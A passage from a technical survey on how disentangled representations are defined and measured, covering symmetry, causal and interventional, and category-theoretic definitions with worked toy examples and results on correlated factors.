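Every transformation in a group has an inverse, but many ordinary changes do not. Suppose the strip has walls, so that a step right leaves an object at position 7 where it is. A step right from either position 6 or position 7 then ends at position 7, and no rule can recover the earlier position. Removing the object also has no inverse, since every position leads to the same empty strip. Creating an object cannot undo the removal unless something else records where the object was.

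Occlusion, when one object hides another, is a slightly different problem, because different states can produce the same image. Higgins and colleagues reply that an observer who can move around can tell the states apart. This helps a robot, but not an encoder that receives single photographs.

The equivariance and separate-subspace conditions still make sense without inverses. On the strip with walls, a step right raises the plain code's first latent by 1, unless it is already 7, and leaves the hue latent unchanged. Applying this rule to the code gives the same result as moving the object and encoding the new image. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) extends both conditions from groups to any algebra of actions, meaning any set of actions with a rule for combining them. It also shows that each disentangled part of an algebra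 can have its own equivariance condition.

Another option is to use a *groupoid*, a structure that keeps the inverses but lets a transformation apply only in some states. For example, a step from position 6 to 7 has an inverse, but no step right exists at position 7. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (2026) uses groupoids for agents in worlds whose symmetries hold only locally. The grid with a second object is one such world.

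### Finding the decomposition from data

Quessard and colleagues tried to learn the group itself, assuming only that rotation matrices could represent it. On the wrap-around grid, their network learned the correct group with or without a penalty on using more than one rotation per action. But without the penalty, the moves mixed the latents, and the measure of entanglement was 0.32. Adding the penalty reduced it to 0.00012, and horizontal and vertical moves each rotated a separate plane. On a smaller grid, the penalty also made predictions over many steps more accurate.

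The decomposition therefore came from the penalty, which favours a code that fits whichever actions the designer supplies. If these are the joint step and the hue step from the earlier example, a joint step needs two rotations when x and c have separate circles but only one when the circles are for x and c − x, so the penalty favours the mixed code. Painter and colleagues removed the need for action labels by having a network estimate which action took place. Their method learned four independent symmetries from pixels.

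Later methods relax some assumptions and keep others:

- *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) combines symmetric and non-symmetric features, but uses a list of the latents that each action must leave alone.
- *LieAugmenter* (2025) discovers unknown continuous symmetries by learning how to transform the training data. It leaves symmetries that no continuous path connects to the identity, such as reflections, to future work.
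- *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) proves that an algorithm can quickly find an unknown subgroup that leaves a target quantity unchanged. The algorithm needs labelled data and a known finite group to search.
- *MIRROR* (2026) learns symmetries from recordings of robots, with encoders for both images and actions, but its designers fix the matrices for the group beforehand.

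*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* comes closest to finding a decomposition without actions, labels or a known group. Its algorithm, GEOMANCER, relies on the curvature of the space of states. If you carry an arrow over a sphere without twisting it, from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around, and back to the pole, it returns pointing 90 degrees away from its original direction. If the space of states is a product of two spheres, such trips turn arrows within each sphere but never from one sphere into the other. GEOMANCER looks for sets of directions that such trips never mix, and it correctly separated artificial spaces with up to five parts.

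The method works only if carrying a tangent vector around a closed loop can turn it within every part, as happens for rotations in three dimensions. In the grid world, the wrap-around positions and hues form a flat space, where every vector returns unchanged. The method therefore can't distinguish the separate position and hue directions from diagonal directions that mix the two.

GEOMANCER also needs the true distances between neighbouring states. In a test on a model rabbit with varying pose and lighting, its average error was 0.024 radians given the true states. Given pixels, the error was 1.25 radians, about the same as the 1.26 expected by chance. Using codes from a β-VAE instead did not help, and the error was 1.30.

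## Causal and interventional definitions

The symmetry definition covers only changes that can be undone. Causal definitions use a broader kind of change, the *intervention*, in which someone sets a variable from outside, which cuts its dependence on its usual causes. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses umbrellas to show how intervening differs from observing. Someone who sees open umbrellas can infer that it is probably raining, but closing the umbrellas does not stop the rain.

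### Seeing and setting

Suppose a workshop has two 3D printers, A and B, and each makes half of the objects. Printer A makes 90% of its objects red and, independently, 90% of them cubes. For printer B, both figures are 10%. All other objects are blue or round. The causal graph is

colour ← printer → shape.

The printer is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables. Of the red objects, 90% come from printer A, so the share of cubes among them is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Now suppose someone picks an object at random and paints it red. Paint does not alter shape, so the probability of a cube is still 50%:

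P(cube | red) = 0.82, but P(cube | do(red)) = 0.5.

The notation do(red) marks an intervention. To calculate its effect without painting anything, we find the share of cubes among each printer's red objects and weight it by that printer's share of all objects. This gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. This method, called adjustment, works here because the printer is the only confounder.

### Factors that share causes

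Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, use printers as their own example of confounding, since some printers can make certain shapes only in certain colours. They define disentanglement first for the process that generates the data, and only then for the encoder. A causal process is disentangled if it has the form

- Gᵢ = fᵢ(Cᵢ, Nᵢ) for each factor Gᵢ, and
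- X = g(G₁, …, G_K, N_X) for the observation X.

Here Cᵢ stands for the confounders that affect factor i, and the N's are independent noise variables. Factors may share causes, but no factor affects another. Colour and shape can therefore be statistically dependent, but they become independent once we know the printer. Setting one of them does not change the distribution of the other.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *C-Disentanglement*, require the same of the latents: setting all but one must not change the distribution of the remaining one. They point out that this condition and statistical independence do not imply each other. The printers show that dependent factors can be causally separate. For the reverse case, let C, N₁ and N₂ be independent standard Gaussians, with

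G₁ = C + N₁ and G₂ = G₁ − 2C + N₂.

The confounder exactly cancels the correlation that G₁ would otherwise produce, so the two factors are independent. But intervening to raise G₁ by 1 still raises G₂ by 1.

To learn causally separate latents, Liu and colleagues use labels that stand in for the confounder, such as the type of fruit in each picture, and require the latents to be independent only within each group that shares a label. Without labels, their condition reduces to ordinary statistical independence. They also cite a result by Wang and Jordan that causally disentangled latents must have factorised support, meaning that any values the latents can take individually can also occur together.

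### A test of robustness

Suter and colleagues test an encoder by setting the factor that a latent is supposed to match and then intervening on the other factors. The latent should not move. Their *interventional robustness score* for one latent takes four steps:

1. Set the matching factor to some value and average the latent over the other factors.
2. Set the other factors as well, and find the furthest that they can push the latent from this average.
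3. Average that distance over the values of the matching factor.
4. Divide by the latent's largest distance from its overall mean when all factors are free to vary, and subtract the result from 1.

The matching factor is the one that gives the highest score. For some latents on the strip, with all 32 combinations equally likely, the scores are these:

| Latent | Matching factor | Score |
|---|---|---|
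| p | Position | 1 |
| cos(πh/2) | Hue | 1 |
| p + h | Position | 0.70 |
| p + 2h (mod 8) | Position | 0.14 |

When position is set, the latent p + h averages p + 1.5, and changing hue can move it up to 1.5 from that average. When all factors vary, the latent ranges from 0 to 10 around a mean of 5, so its score is 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.7. The last latent is the remainder that received a perfect modularity score based on mutual information. Intervening shows that it mixes factors, because every step in hue changes it.

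Suter and colleagues found something similar in trained networks when they compared five kinds of variational autoencoder, each with ten latents, on pictures of simple shapes. One latent was very informative about the size of the shape and ranked in the top third for modularity based on mutual information. But it ranked in the bottom 4% for robustness, because changing the position or orientation could also shift it considerably. Measures that look at one factor at a time can also miss rare effects. The robustness score, however, does not measure whether the code keeps every factor, so the position-only code gets a perfect score.

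The data in this experiment contained every combination of factors once, so there was no confounding, and conditioning on a factor gave the same result as intervening on it.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu and colleagues set two conditions. Consistency means that fixing a latent fixes its factor, and restrictiveness means that changing a latent changes only its factor. They test both by decoding pairs of codes and comparing the factors in the two images. They sample the varying latents conditional on the fixed ones, so the factors need not be independent.

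With two latents and two factors, the first latent is consistent with its factor exactly when the second is restricted to its own factor. Two codes for the strip show that none of consistency, restrictiveness and modularity implies another. Code A is the earlier example, with latents p and h − p (mod 4). Code B splits hue into two bits. One latent, 2p + (h mod 2), combines position with the last bit, and the other, h/2 rounded down, holds the first bit.

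| Latent | Intended factor | Consistent | Restricted | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: p | Position | Yes | No | Yes |
| A: h − p (mod 4) | Hue | No | Yes | No |
| B: 2p + (h mod 2) | Position | Yes | No | No |
| B: h/2, rounded down | Hue | No | Yes | Yes |

At p = 5 and h = 2, code B is (10, 1). Any picture whose first latent is 10 has its object at position 5, so this latent is consistent with position. But raising it to 11 changes the hue from 2 to 3, so it is not restricted to position. Nor is it modular, which would require it to depend on only one factor, because it also carries one bit about hue. Modularity concerns which factors determine a latent, whereas consistency and restrictiveness concern what the latent determines in the picture, either alone or with the other latents held fixed.

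Shu and colleagues work out rules for combining these conditions over sets of latents. If latents 1 and 2 together are consistent with size and shape, and latents 2 and 3 together with shape and colour, then latent 2 alone is consistent with shape. A designer can therefore derive what several weak sources of information about the factors jointly guarantee.

They also state both conditions for encoders. Encoder consistency fixes a factor, redraws the others and requires the latent to stay the same. This is nearly the robustness test of Suter and colleagues, except that it redraws the other factors only from values that occur together with the fixed one. If a workshop made only red cubes and blue balls, a latent that measured colour would never change while the shape was fixed, so it would satisfy the formula alone as a latent for shape. It would fail the robustness test, because painting a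 cube blue would change it. But encoder consistency is easier to check, since it requires only pairs of images that share a factor, such as photographs of different people wearing the same glasses, and not the factor's value.

### When rain wets the road

A disentangled causal process cannot have both rain and the wetness of a road among its factors, because rain affects wetness. Schölkopf and colleagues drop this restriction. In *causal representation learning*, the aim is to recover variables S₁, …, S_n that may cause each other, together with their causal graph, from observations such as images. Each variable follows an equation

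Sᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for its direct causes, or parents, and the noise variables Uᵢ are independent. Most earlier work on disentangling is the special case in which no variable has parents.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the road is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. If the road is wet, the probability of rain is 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. Wetting the road with a hose leaves the probability of rain at 30%. Making it rain raises the probability of a wet road from 34% to 90%.

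Two codes can describe this world. One has a latent for rain and a latent for wetness. The other replaces wetness with an "exception" latent, which is 1 on days when the road does not match the weather and 0 otherwise. The exception latent is the noise variable in the equation for wetness, and it equals 1 on 10% of days whether or not it rains.

| | Rain and wetness | Rain and exception |
|---|---|---|
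| Latents are independent | No | Yes |
| Someone makes it rain | Usually both change | Only rain changes |
| Someone hoses the road on a dry day | Only wetness changes | Only exception changes |
| Rain starts, but a cover keeps the road dry | Only rain changes | Both change |

(For the second and fourth rows, the day starts dry with a dry road.)

Under a definition based on independence, the better code is rain and exception. Under a definition that requires one factor per latent, it is rain and wetness, because reading wetness from the exception code takes both latents. Causal representation learning also uses rain and wetness. Wetness must be able to change alone, as it does when someone hoses the road. Rain need not be able to change without wetness, because the code is supposed to capture rain's effect on the road. Rain changes alone only if someone also intervenes on the road.

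Suter and colleagues' definition of a disentangled process excludes cases where one factor causes another, as rain causes wetness, but the robustness test of the encoder allows them. The rain and wetness code passes the test because wetness is set before the rain is changed, so the rain can no longer affect it. The exception latent fails as a latent for wetness because it changes when rain falls around a covered road.

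Schölkopf and colleagues suggest a network in which an encoder outputs noise variables, causal equations turn these into causal variables, and a decoder generates the image from the causal variables. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), a survey, describes models in which a "causal layer" uses linear equations to turn the noise variables into causal variables.

### Independent variables and independent mechanisms

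Rain and wetness are statistically dependent, but their *mechanisms* can be independent. A variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes. Here the mechanisms are P(rain) and P(wet | rain), and their product is the joint distribution. The principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, as Schölkopf and colleagues state it, is that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others.

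Consider a second town with the same kind of road but rain on 60% of days. Only one of the two mechanisms differs. The same joint distribution can also be written backwards, as P(wet) × P(rain | wet), and then both parts differ:

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| P(rain) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| P(wet), given rain / no rain | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| P(wet) | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| P(rain), given a wet road | 0.79 | 0.93 |

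Schölkopf and colleagues call a split of the distribution disentangled if it follows the causal direction and entangled if it goes backward. In their example of weather stations, Austria and Switzerland have different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. Schölkopf and colleagues expect small changes in a distribution to affect only a few mechanisms, a hypothesis they call *sparse mechanism shift*.

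In this sense, a disentangled representation may have strongly dependent latents. The presence of a fork and the presence of a knife are often dependent, as Schölkopf and colleagues note, but we might still want a latent for each. Variables are independent in the special case where their mechanisms are independent and none of them causes another.

Changes of mechanism can also distinguish between codes when independence cannot. Two independent standard Gaussian factors, s₁ and s₂, have the same joint distribution after a 45-degree rotation. If an intervention raises the variance of s₁ from 1 to 4, only one mechanism changes in the unrotated code. In the rotated code, both latents now have variance 2.5 and they acquire a covariance of 1.5, so two mechanisms change. A learner that minimizes the number of changed mechanisms will choose the unrotated code.

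Much of the theory since 2021 concerns how many such changes are enough. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reports a 2023 result for linear causal models whose latents are mapped linearly to observations. One perfect intervention per latent, which makes that latent independent of its causes, is sufficient to recover the model and, in the worst case, necessary. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows more general maps, as well as interventions that affect several latents at once or only weaken the influence of their causes, but it assumes that the mechanisms change sufficiently between environments. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes another result, in which linear Gaussian latents can be recovered up to order and scale from data in varied contexts, but this requires a reference condition in which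 the causal influences vanish.

Some definitions rely on neither independent variables nor independent causal mechanisms. Like the latter, *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) places independence in the process that generates the data instead of in the data's distribution, and it recovers subspaces while assuming little about how the latents are distributed. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* argues that neither statistical independence nor causal direction defines a factor. It proposes to recover the factors first and then work out which causes which, using domain knowledge or a few interventions.

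### What a causal representation must satisfy

Recent work usually requires recovering the causal variables up to order and rescaling, as for independent factors. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, call this component-wise identifiability. They consider a weaker version, in which blocks of latents match blocks of causal variables, often more realistic. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) defines the weaker version as requiring each recovered block to be an invertible function of the true block, unaffected by other variables or noise. If rain and wetness formed one block, a code could mix them freely but could not include the color of a passing car.

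Li and colleagues also list the constraints that make a representation causal. One compares observations before and after an intervention and requires everything not downstream of the intervention to stay the same. Under this constraint, making it rain may change the latent for wetness but not one for the day of the week. In their experiments, how well such constraints worked depended strongly on the training task paired with them, such as reconstructing the image or predicting hidden parts of it.

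*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) defines a representation as causally valid for a given calculation if replacing the true variables with the learned latents leaves the answer unchanged. This can be stricter than requiring recovery up to rescaling. A latent equal to the cube of the temperature meets that recovery standard, but using it to estimate how many degrees the temperature drops per hundred metres of altitude would give the wrong number.

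### Interventions that nobody can define

All these definitions assume that we know what it means to set a factor. We do know this for the settings of a graphics program. But we may be unable to intervene on a real-world factor, and, separately, the intervention may have no definite meaning.

The practical worry that hardly anyone can make it rain is easier to answer, because, as Schölkopf and colleagues note, an intervention need not be a deliberate act. P(rain) changed in the second town without anyone manipulating the weather. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) says that intervening on unobserved variables "might seem strange at first glance", but that drugs and surgery do it all the time. A treatment may act on a biological process that involves many genes, and that process can be a more useful causal variable than any single gene.

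*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses a well-known example, the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. In its simplified model, LDL and HDL cholesterol are independent standard Gaussians, and the average heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. Across the population, one more unit of total cholesterol is associated with an average score half a unit higher. But raising the total by one unit through LDL increases the average score by two, while raising it through HDL decreases the score by one. Setting total cholesterol to 1 therefore has no single effect, even though total cholesterol is easy to measure and a latent could match it perfectly.

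One defence is to count an action as an intervention on total cholesterol only if it leaves every other mechanism alone. Jørgensen and colleagues show that this can become circular. Suppose that A causes B in a model, but an experimenter sets B and sees A change. A defender of the model can reply that the experimenter must have intervened on A too. If an action counts as an intervention only when its results match the model's prediction, no experiment can refute a model that fits the passive observations.

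They prove that four reasonable-looking rules force this circularity:

- An action that has the same result as an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- One action does not count as two interventions with different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates new dependencies does not count as an intervention.

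A testable theory has to drop at least one of them. One option is to count only actions that make the variables they set independent of those variables' causes. Another is to count only the simplest action that has the intended direct effect. Under the second option, a study of smoking would count taking up smoking, but not taking up smoking together with a strict exercise routine. Each option makes some models testable, but a model that passes under one may fail under the other.

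Jørgensen and colleagues define a causal representation relative to a set of interventions and a rule for matching actions to them. A representation qualifies if some causal model over its latents correctly predicts the results of those actions. Many representations can meet this definition, including one that always returns 0, so the definition must also require that the representation preserve information. Recovering the assumed latents up to order and rescaling does not guarantee a valid model, because the recovery proofs cover the environments in the data, but a valid model must correctly predict the results of any action someone might take later.

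The objection applies to some factors more than others. Painting a cube, hosing a road and changing a setting in a graphics program have fairly definite effects, so the interventional definitions are testable for the factors these actions change. For a summary variable such as total cholesterol, the definitions have no definite meaning until someone specifies which actions count as interventions.

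## Which definitions imply which

Worked examples can show that two definitions disagree, but not that one follows from another. To find out which definitions imply which, Zhang and Sugiyama restated several of them in category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Most of their argument needs only the idea of a map that respects a product. The settings of the strip are pairs (p, h), and the set of all pairs is the product of the set of positions and the set of hues. A code also has parts, and the map from settings to codes respects the product if position alone determines one part and hue alone determines the other.

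They assume that every combination of factor values is possible, that different combinations produce different images, and that the code is already divided into one part per factor, where each part may contain several latents.

### Modularity and explicitness as properties of maps

A code m is *modular* if it splits into one function per factor:

m(p, h) = (m₁(p), m₂(h)).

An equivalent test holds the position fixed and changes the hue. The first part of the code must never change, and the second part must pass the same test with the factors swapped. For a code without noise, a perfect interventional robustness score requires this of each part and its intended factor.

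A code is *explicit* if some decoder r recovers the factors, so that r(m(p, h)) = (p, h). The decoder may be arbitrarily complicated, so this definition is closer to Eastwood and Williams's informativeness than to Ridgeway and Mozer's linear test. The code consisting of the remainders when p + 2h is divided by 8 and p + h is divided by 4 is explicit in this sense but not modular.

A *modular decoder* also preserves the product structure. It recovers position from only the first part and hue from only the second. Zhang and Sugiyama relate this property to compactness, because a user who needs one factor can discard the other parts. They see little harm in a part that contains several latents.

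### Four test codes

Zhang and Sugiyama use four simple codes to show what each condition leaves out. Versions of them for the strip are:

| Code | At p = 5, h = 2 | Modular | Explicit | Modular decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (0, 0) | Yes | No | No |
| Rotated | (7, 3) | No | Yes | No |
| Duplicated | ((5, 2), (5, 2)) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Redundant | ((5, 5), 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

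The constant code is perfectly modular because a part that never changes cannot respond to the wrong factor, but it carries no information about the factors. The rotated code is the mixed code (p + h, p − h), in which neither part alone determines either factor.

The duplicated code puts both factors in both parts. A modular decoder can still take the position from the first part and the hue from the second, and ignore the rest, so having a modular decoder doesn't guarantee a modular code. Zhang and Sugiyama considered adding a rule that no part may determine another part's factor, but rejected it because it is hard to show that no suitable decoder exists. The rule would also be too weak. If the first part held the position and only the last bit of the hue, it would not determine the hue but would still change with it.

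The redundant code stores position twice in the same part. It meets all three conditions, but only 32 of the 256 possible combinations of its entries correspond to a picture. The value ((5, 6), 2), for example, does not. This matters to someone who generates images by changing the code directly, and for that use Zhang and Sugiyama suggest also requiring every code value to come from some setting of the factors.

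### Why two conditions are enough

Their main theorem for ordinary functions is that a modular and explicit code always has a modular decoder. The proof builds the decoder from r. To recover position from the first part of a code, z₁, the decoder pairs z₁ with m₂(0), the second part for hue 0, applies r to the pair, and keeps the position. If z₁ came from position p, the pair is m(p, 0), the code of a real picture, so r returns (p, 0). The same method recovers hue from the second part.

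Zhang and Sugiyama conclude that modularity and explicitness should be the defining properties of disentanglement. The constant code shows that modularity alone isn't enough, and the rotated and duplicated codes show that explicitness alone isn't enough either. Together, the two properties imply compactness, in the sense of a modular decoder, so compactness need not be a separate requirement.

Shu and colleagues derive a similar structure from definitions stated in terms of the generator. Suppose a group of latents is both consistent with its factors and restricted to them, and the model reproduces the distribution of the data. Then one invertible function links that group to its factors, and another links the remaining latents to the remaining factors.

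### The same product for transformations

The symmetry definition applies the same idea to transformations. On the strip with its ends joined, a transformation is a pair (a, b), a shift by a positions and a change of b hues. The definition requires it to act on the two parts of the code separately:

(a, b)·(z₁, z₂) = (a·z₁, b·z₂).

In this example, the symmetry definition implies modularity. A hue step leaves z₁ unchanged, and repeated hue steps reach every hue, so z₁ can depend only on position. By the same reasoning, z₂ can depend only on hue. Conversely, a modular and explicit code satisfies the symmetry definition. We can shift the position in a code by decoding it from z₁, shifting it and encoding the result, while leaving z₂ unchanged.

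The mixed code satisfies the symmetry definition only because Higgins and colleagues let the parts lie along tilted axes. Zhang and Sugiyama fix the parts in advance. If those parts are the two latents themselves, the mixed code fails both definitions.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved that the constant code satisfies the symmetry definition, since every transformation can leave its single value unchanged. Zhang and Sugiyama therefore also require *faithfulness*, which means that different transformations must act differently on the codes. Faithfulness is stricter than requiring each subgroup to change its own part of the code. Suppose the first part records only whether the position is odd or even. A step right changes it, but a shift of two positions has the same effect as no shift, so the code is not faithful.

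Zhang and Sugiyama prove that explicitness implies faithfulness whenever different transformations have different effects on the world. Faithfulness does not imply explicitness. For example, if the object could be a square or a circle and no transformation changed its shape, the code (p, h) would be faithful but would omit the shape.

### Noisy codes and changing data

Knowing each part of a function's output is enough to know the whole output, but knowing the separate distributions of two latents, the *marginals*, is not enough to know their joint distribution. For example, two latents that are each 0 or 1 with probability one half may be independent or always equal. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues goes further, because in its counterexamples even the joint distributions match, although Zhang and Sugiyama present the theorem as a restatement of this fact about marginals.

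For a noisy encoder, Zhang and Sugiyama first require the parts to be independent given the factors. At p = 5 and h = 2, for instance, the noise in one part must give no information about the noise in the other. Total correlation, by contrast, also counts dependence that comes from the factors themselves. Modularity then requires each part to give no information about the other factors once its own factor is known, however those factors depend on it.

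The last clause closes what Zhang and Sugiyama call a common loophole. Criteria based on mutual information between factors and latents assume one fixed distribution of the factors, but the data may change after training. The latent p + 2h (mod 8) shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a first data set contains all 32 combinations equally often, and a second contains only positions 0 and 4, again with all hues equally likely:

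| Positions in the data | Bits about position | Bits about hue | Modularity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The encoder is the same in both cases, and its latent depends on both position and hue. The latent looks like a perfect latent for position in the first data set and for hue in the second. It fails the definition based on functions both times, because changing the hue at a fixed position changes the latent.

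Comparing latents one or two at a time can also hide duplication. In *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, Tokui and Sato (2021) consider codes that contain each factor once and then a rotated copy of all of them, such as (p, h, p + h, p − h) for the strip. The mutual information gap, which compares the two latents most informative about each factor, averages 0.70 out of 1 for this code. But the last two latents together determine both factors, so none of the information in the first two is unique to them. Tokui and Sato therefore subtract the information in all the other latents combined, which gives a score of 0. Zhang and Sugiyama accept the redundant code, but Tokui and Sato's score for position in it would also be 0. This score still assumes a fixed distribution of factors, and Zhang and Sugiyama list it among the criteria with the loophole.

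### What the assumptions leave out

The comparison takes the factors as given, so it does not test whether position and hue are the right ones. It also assumes that different factor settings produce different images, which excludes hidden objects and quarter turns of a square. Without this assumption, an encoder could fail only because the chosen factors cannot be determined from the images.

The theorem requires every combination to be possible, because its proof needs a picture for the pair (p, 0). If all cubes were red and all balls blue, a code could store colour in one part and leave the part for shape constant. The code would be modular, and it would be explicit because colour would reveal shape, but no decoder could read shape from the part for shape.

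If the images also vary in some unlabelled way, such as their background, the same factor values can produce several images and perhaps several codes. Zhang and Sugiyama handle this with relations, which may link one input to any number of outputs, including none. Relations have the same difficulty as distributions, because knowing that each of two latents can be 0 or 1 is not enough to determine which of the four pairs can occur.

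The known division of the code is another strong assumption. With three latents and two factors, for example, someone has to decide whether to group the middle latent with the first or the last. Zhang and Sugiyama leave open both this problem and how a network could learn a code that meets their definition.

### From definitions to measures

Trained networks rarely meet an exact definition, so the next step was to measure how far they fall short. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, give rules for turning a logical definition into a number:

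| In the definition | In the measure |
|---|---|
| a equals b | Distance between a and b |
| Both conditions hold | Sum of their two values |
| For all | Maximum, sum or average |
| There exists | Smallest achievable value |
| If A, then B | Value of B minus value of A, or 0 if negative |

A value of zero on a measure provably guarantees that the corresponding definition holds. When the definition holds, the value is also zero, unless the definition contains an "if … then". The exception arises because the measures were designed for a network to minimise by gradual adjustment, and no continuous operation matches "if … then" exactly.

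One of the resulting measures of modularity fixes each factor in turn and averages the variance of that factor's part of the code as the other factors change. This is 0 for the plain code. For the mixed code, changing the hue gives the first latent a variance of 1.25, and changing the position gives the second a variance of 5.25, for a total of 6.5. Zhang and Sugiyama report scores as e⁻ˣ, where x is the measured value, so a perfect score is 1 and the mixed code scores about 0.002. However, dividing both latents by 100 raises the mixed code's score above 0.999 without separating the factors, so only a score of exactly 1 has a guaranteed meaning.

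Their experiments show the same problem. They tested hand-made codes for three factors, each with eleven values from 0 to 1. On the variance measure, a random code scored 0.78 and a rotated one 0.80. Other measures derived from the same definition gave lower scores. The one that used the largest distance instead of the variance gave both codes 0.05.

A version of the duplicated code, with seven latents divided into three parts, scored between 0.06 and 0.67 on the new measures of modularity but a perfect 1 on Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score. The results differ because of how the code is divided. Each latent holds a single factor, so a score computed from separate latents detects no mixing, but two of the parts contain all three factors.

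### Other attempts to unify the definitions

Almudévar and Ortega base their account on information theory. They call a part *minimal* if it contains information only about its own factor, and *sufficient* if it contains all the information about that factor. If the encoder has no noise and every combination of factors occurs, every part is sufficient exactly when the decoder is modular. Minimality is modularity plus the requirement that the part contain no information about nuisances such as the background. Of the four test codes, the constant one is minimal but not sufficient, the duplicated one is sufficient but not minimal, the redundant one is both, and the rotated one is neither.

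They prove that a part is sufficient exactly when the whole code determines the factor and the other parts add nothing to what the factor's own part reveals. They also prove that a minimal part is invariant to the other factors and to nuisances, once its own factor is known. They then describe disentanglement under these four properties as equivalent to minimality and sufficiency, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the part for position also holds one bit that is 1 exactly when either the hue is odd or the background is dark, but not both. If odd hues and dark backgrounds each occur half the time, independently, this bit gives no information about hue alone or background alone. Both invariances hold, but the part isn't minimal. Almudévar and Ortega mention such joint effects as a reason to measure minimality directly.

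Their conditional test detects the latent p + 2h (mod 8), which still carries 2 bits about hue once the position is known. But the scores they derive from minimality and sufficiency depend on the distribution of the factors. They want this dependence because they think a latent that mixes two strongly dependent factors should score higher than one that mixes independent factors, since most of the first latent's information still concerns the intended factor. Zhang and Sugiyama instead define modularity so that it depends only on the encoder and the possible settings of the factors.

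*Disentangling Hyperedges through the Lens of Category Theory* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the categorical approach to networks in which one link can join any number of nodes, and proposes a new criterion for separating the hidden meanings of those links.

*Mechanistic Independence* also defines disentanglement by a map that splits into one function per factor, but it compares a learned decoder with the true generative process instead of examining an encoder. The definition allows different factor settings to produce the same image, as when two identical objects swap places. Some combinations of factors may be missing, as long as each factor can change slightly from any possible setting. A partial version allows one part of the code to hold several factors.

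The same paper addresses the learning problem that Zhang and Sugiyama set aside. In the simplest case, each factor affects its own set of pixels and cannot be divided into smaller factors that do the same. If a smooth decoder reproduces the images and its parts also affect separate pixels, it must recover the factors, at least for small changes around each setting. Further conditions on the space of settings extend the result to the whole space. The simplest case excludes the strip, where position and hue change some of the same pixels, but other versions of the theorem allow overlap.

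## Correlated factors

Taller people usually have longer feet. Height and foot length are still different properties, and anyone can picture a tall person with small feet, but a collection of photographs will contain few such people. Their rarity affects statistical independence but not modularity, when modularity is defined by which factors determine each latent.

### Two codes for height and foot length

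The example comes from Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. To put numbers on it, let s₁ be height and s₂ foot length, both in standard deviations from the average, and let them be jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8. A code that outputs the two factors unchanged has a total correlation of

−½ ln(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51 nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Other codes keep the same information and have independent latents:

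| Latents | Total correlation | Height up by 1 | Foot length up by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, s₂ | 0.51 | +1, 0 | 0, +1 |
| (s₁ + s₂)/√2, (s₁ − s₂)/√2 | 0 | +0.71, +0.71 | +0.71, −0.71 |
| s₁, (s₂ − 0.8s₁)/0.6 | 0 | +1, −1.33 | 0, +1.67 |

The latents in the second row each mix the two factors. They have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and are uncorrelated, which for Gaussian variables means they are independent. The code in the third row keeps height and replaces foot length with its difference from the length expected at that height, much as the "exception" latent replaced the wetness of the road.

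No code for these correlated factors can be independent, modular and lossless at once. If each latent is an invertible function of its own factor, the latents depend on each other exactly as much as the factors do, so the total correlation stays at 0.51.

### Why a fixed prior favours mixing

Träuble and colleagues proved that the conflict affects training as well as definitions. Their Proposition 1 concerns a model that draws latents z from a prior and turns them into images, as the decoder of a variational autoencoder does. It makes these assumptions:

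- The prior is fixed in advance, and its coordinates are independent.
- The true factors are not independent.
- Some smooth, invertible map with a smooth inverse turns the distribution of the factors into the prior.
- The model maps latents to factor values by a map of this kind, and then draws images from those values exactly as the true process does.

Under these assumptions, the model can match the data distribution only if its latents are entangled, meaning that they do not recover the factors up to order and rescaling.

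The proof compares the true distribution over the factors with the one the model implies. If the model is disentangled, each factor is a function of one latent. Because the latents are independent, the implied factors are too, so the model produces tall people with small feet far too often. An entangled model can avoid this by using the map in the third assumption.

For height and foot length, the best disentangled model matches the distribution of each factor and omits only the dependence between them, so its average log-likelihood falls short of the optimum by the total correlation, 0.51 nats per image. This assumes that an image determines its factors. If long coats hid everybody's feet, the model could be wrong about foot length without lowering its log-likelihood.

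The proposition depends mostly on the first assumption. If the prior's two coordinates had a correlation of 0.8, the plain code would fit the data perfectly. The proposition is therefore an objection to independent priors, which most of the methods use, and not to modular codes. It also describes only the optimum, which a trained network may not reach.

### What trained networks did

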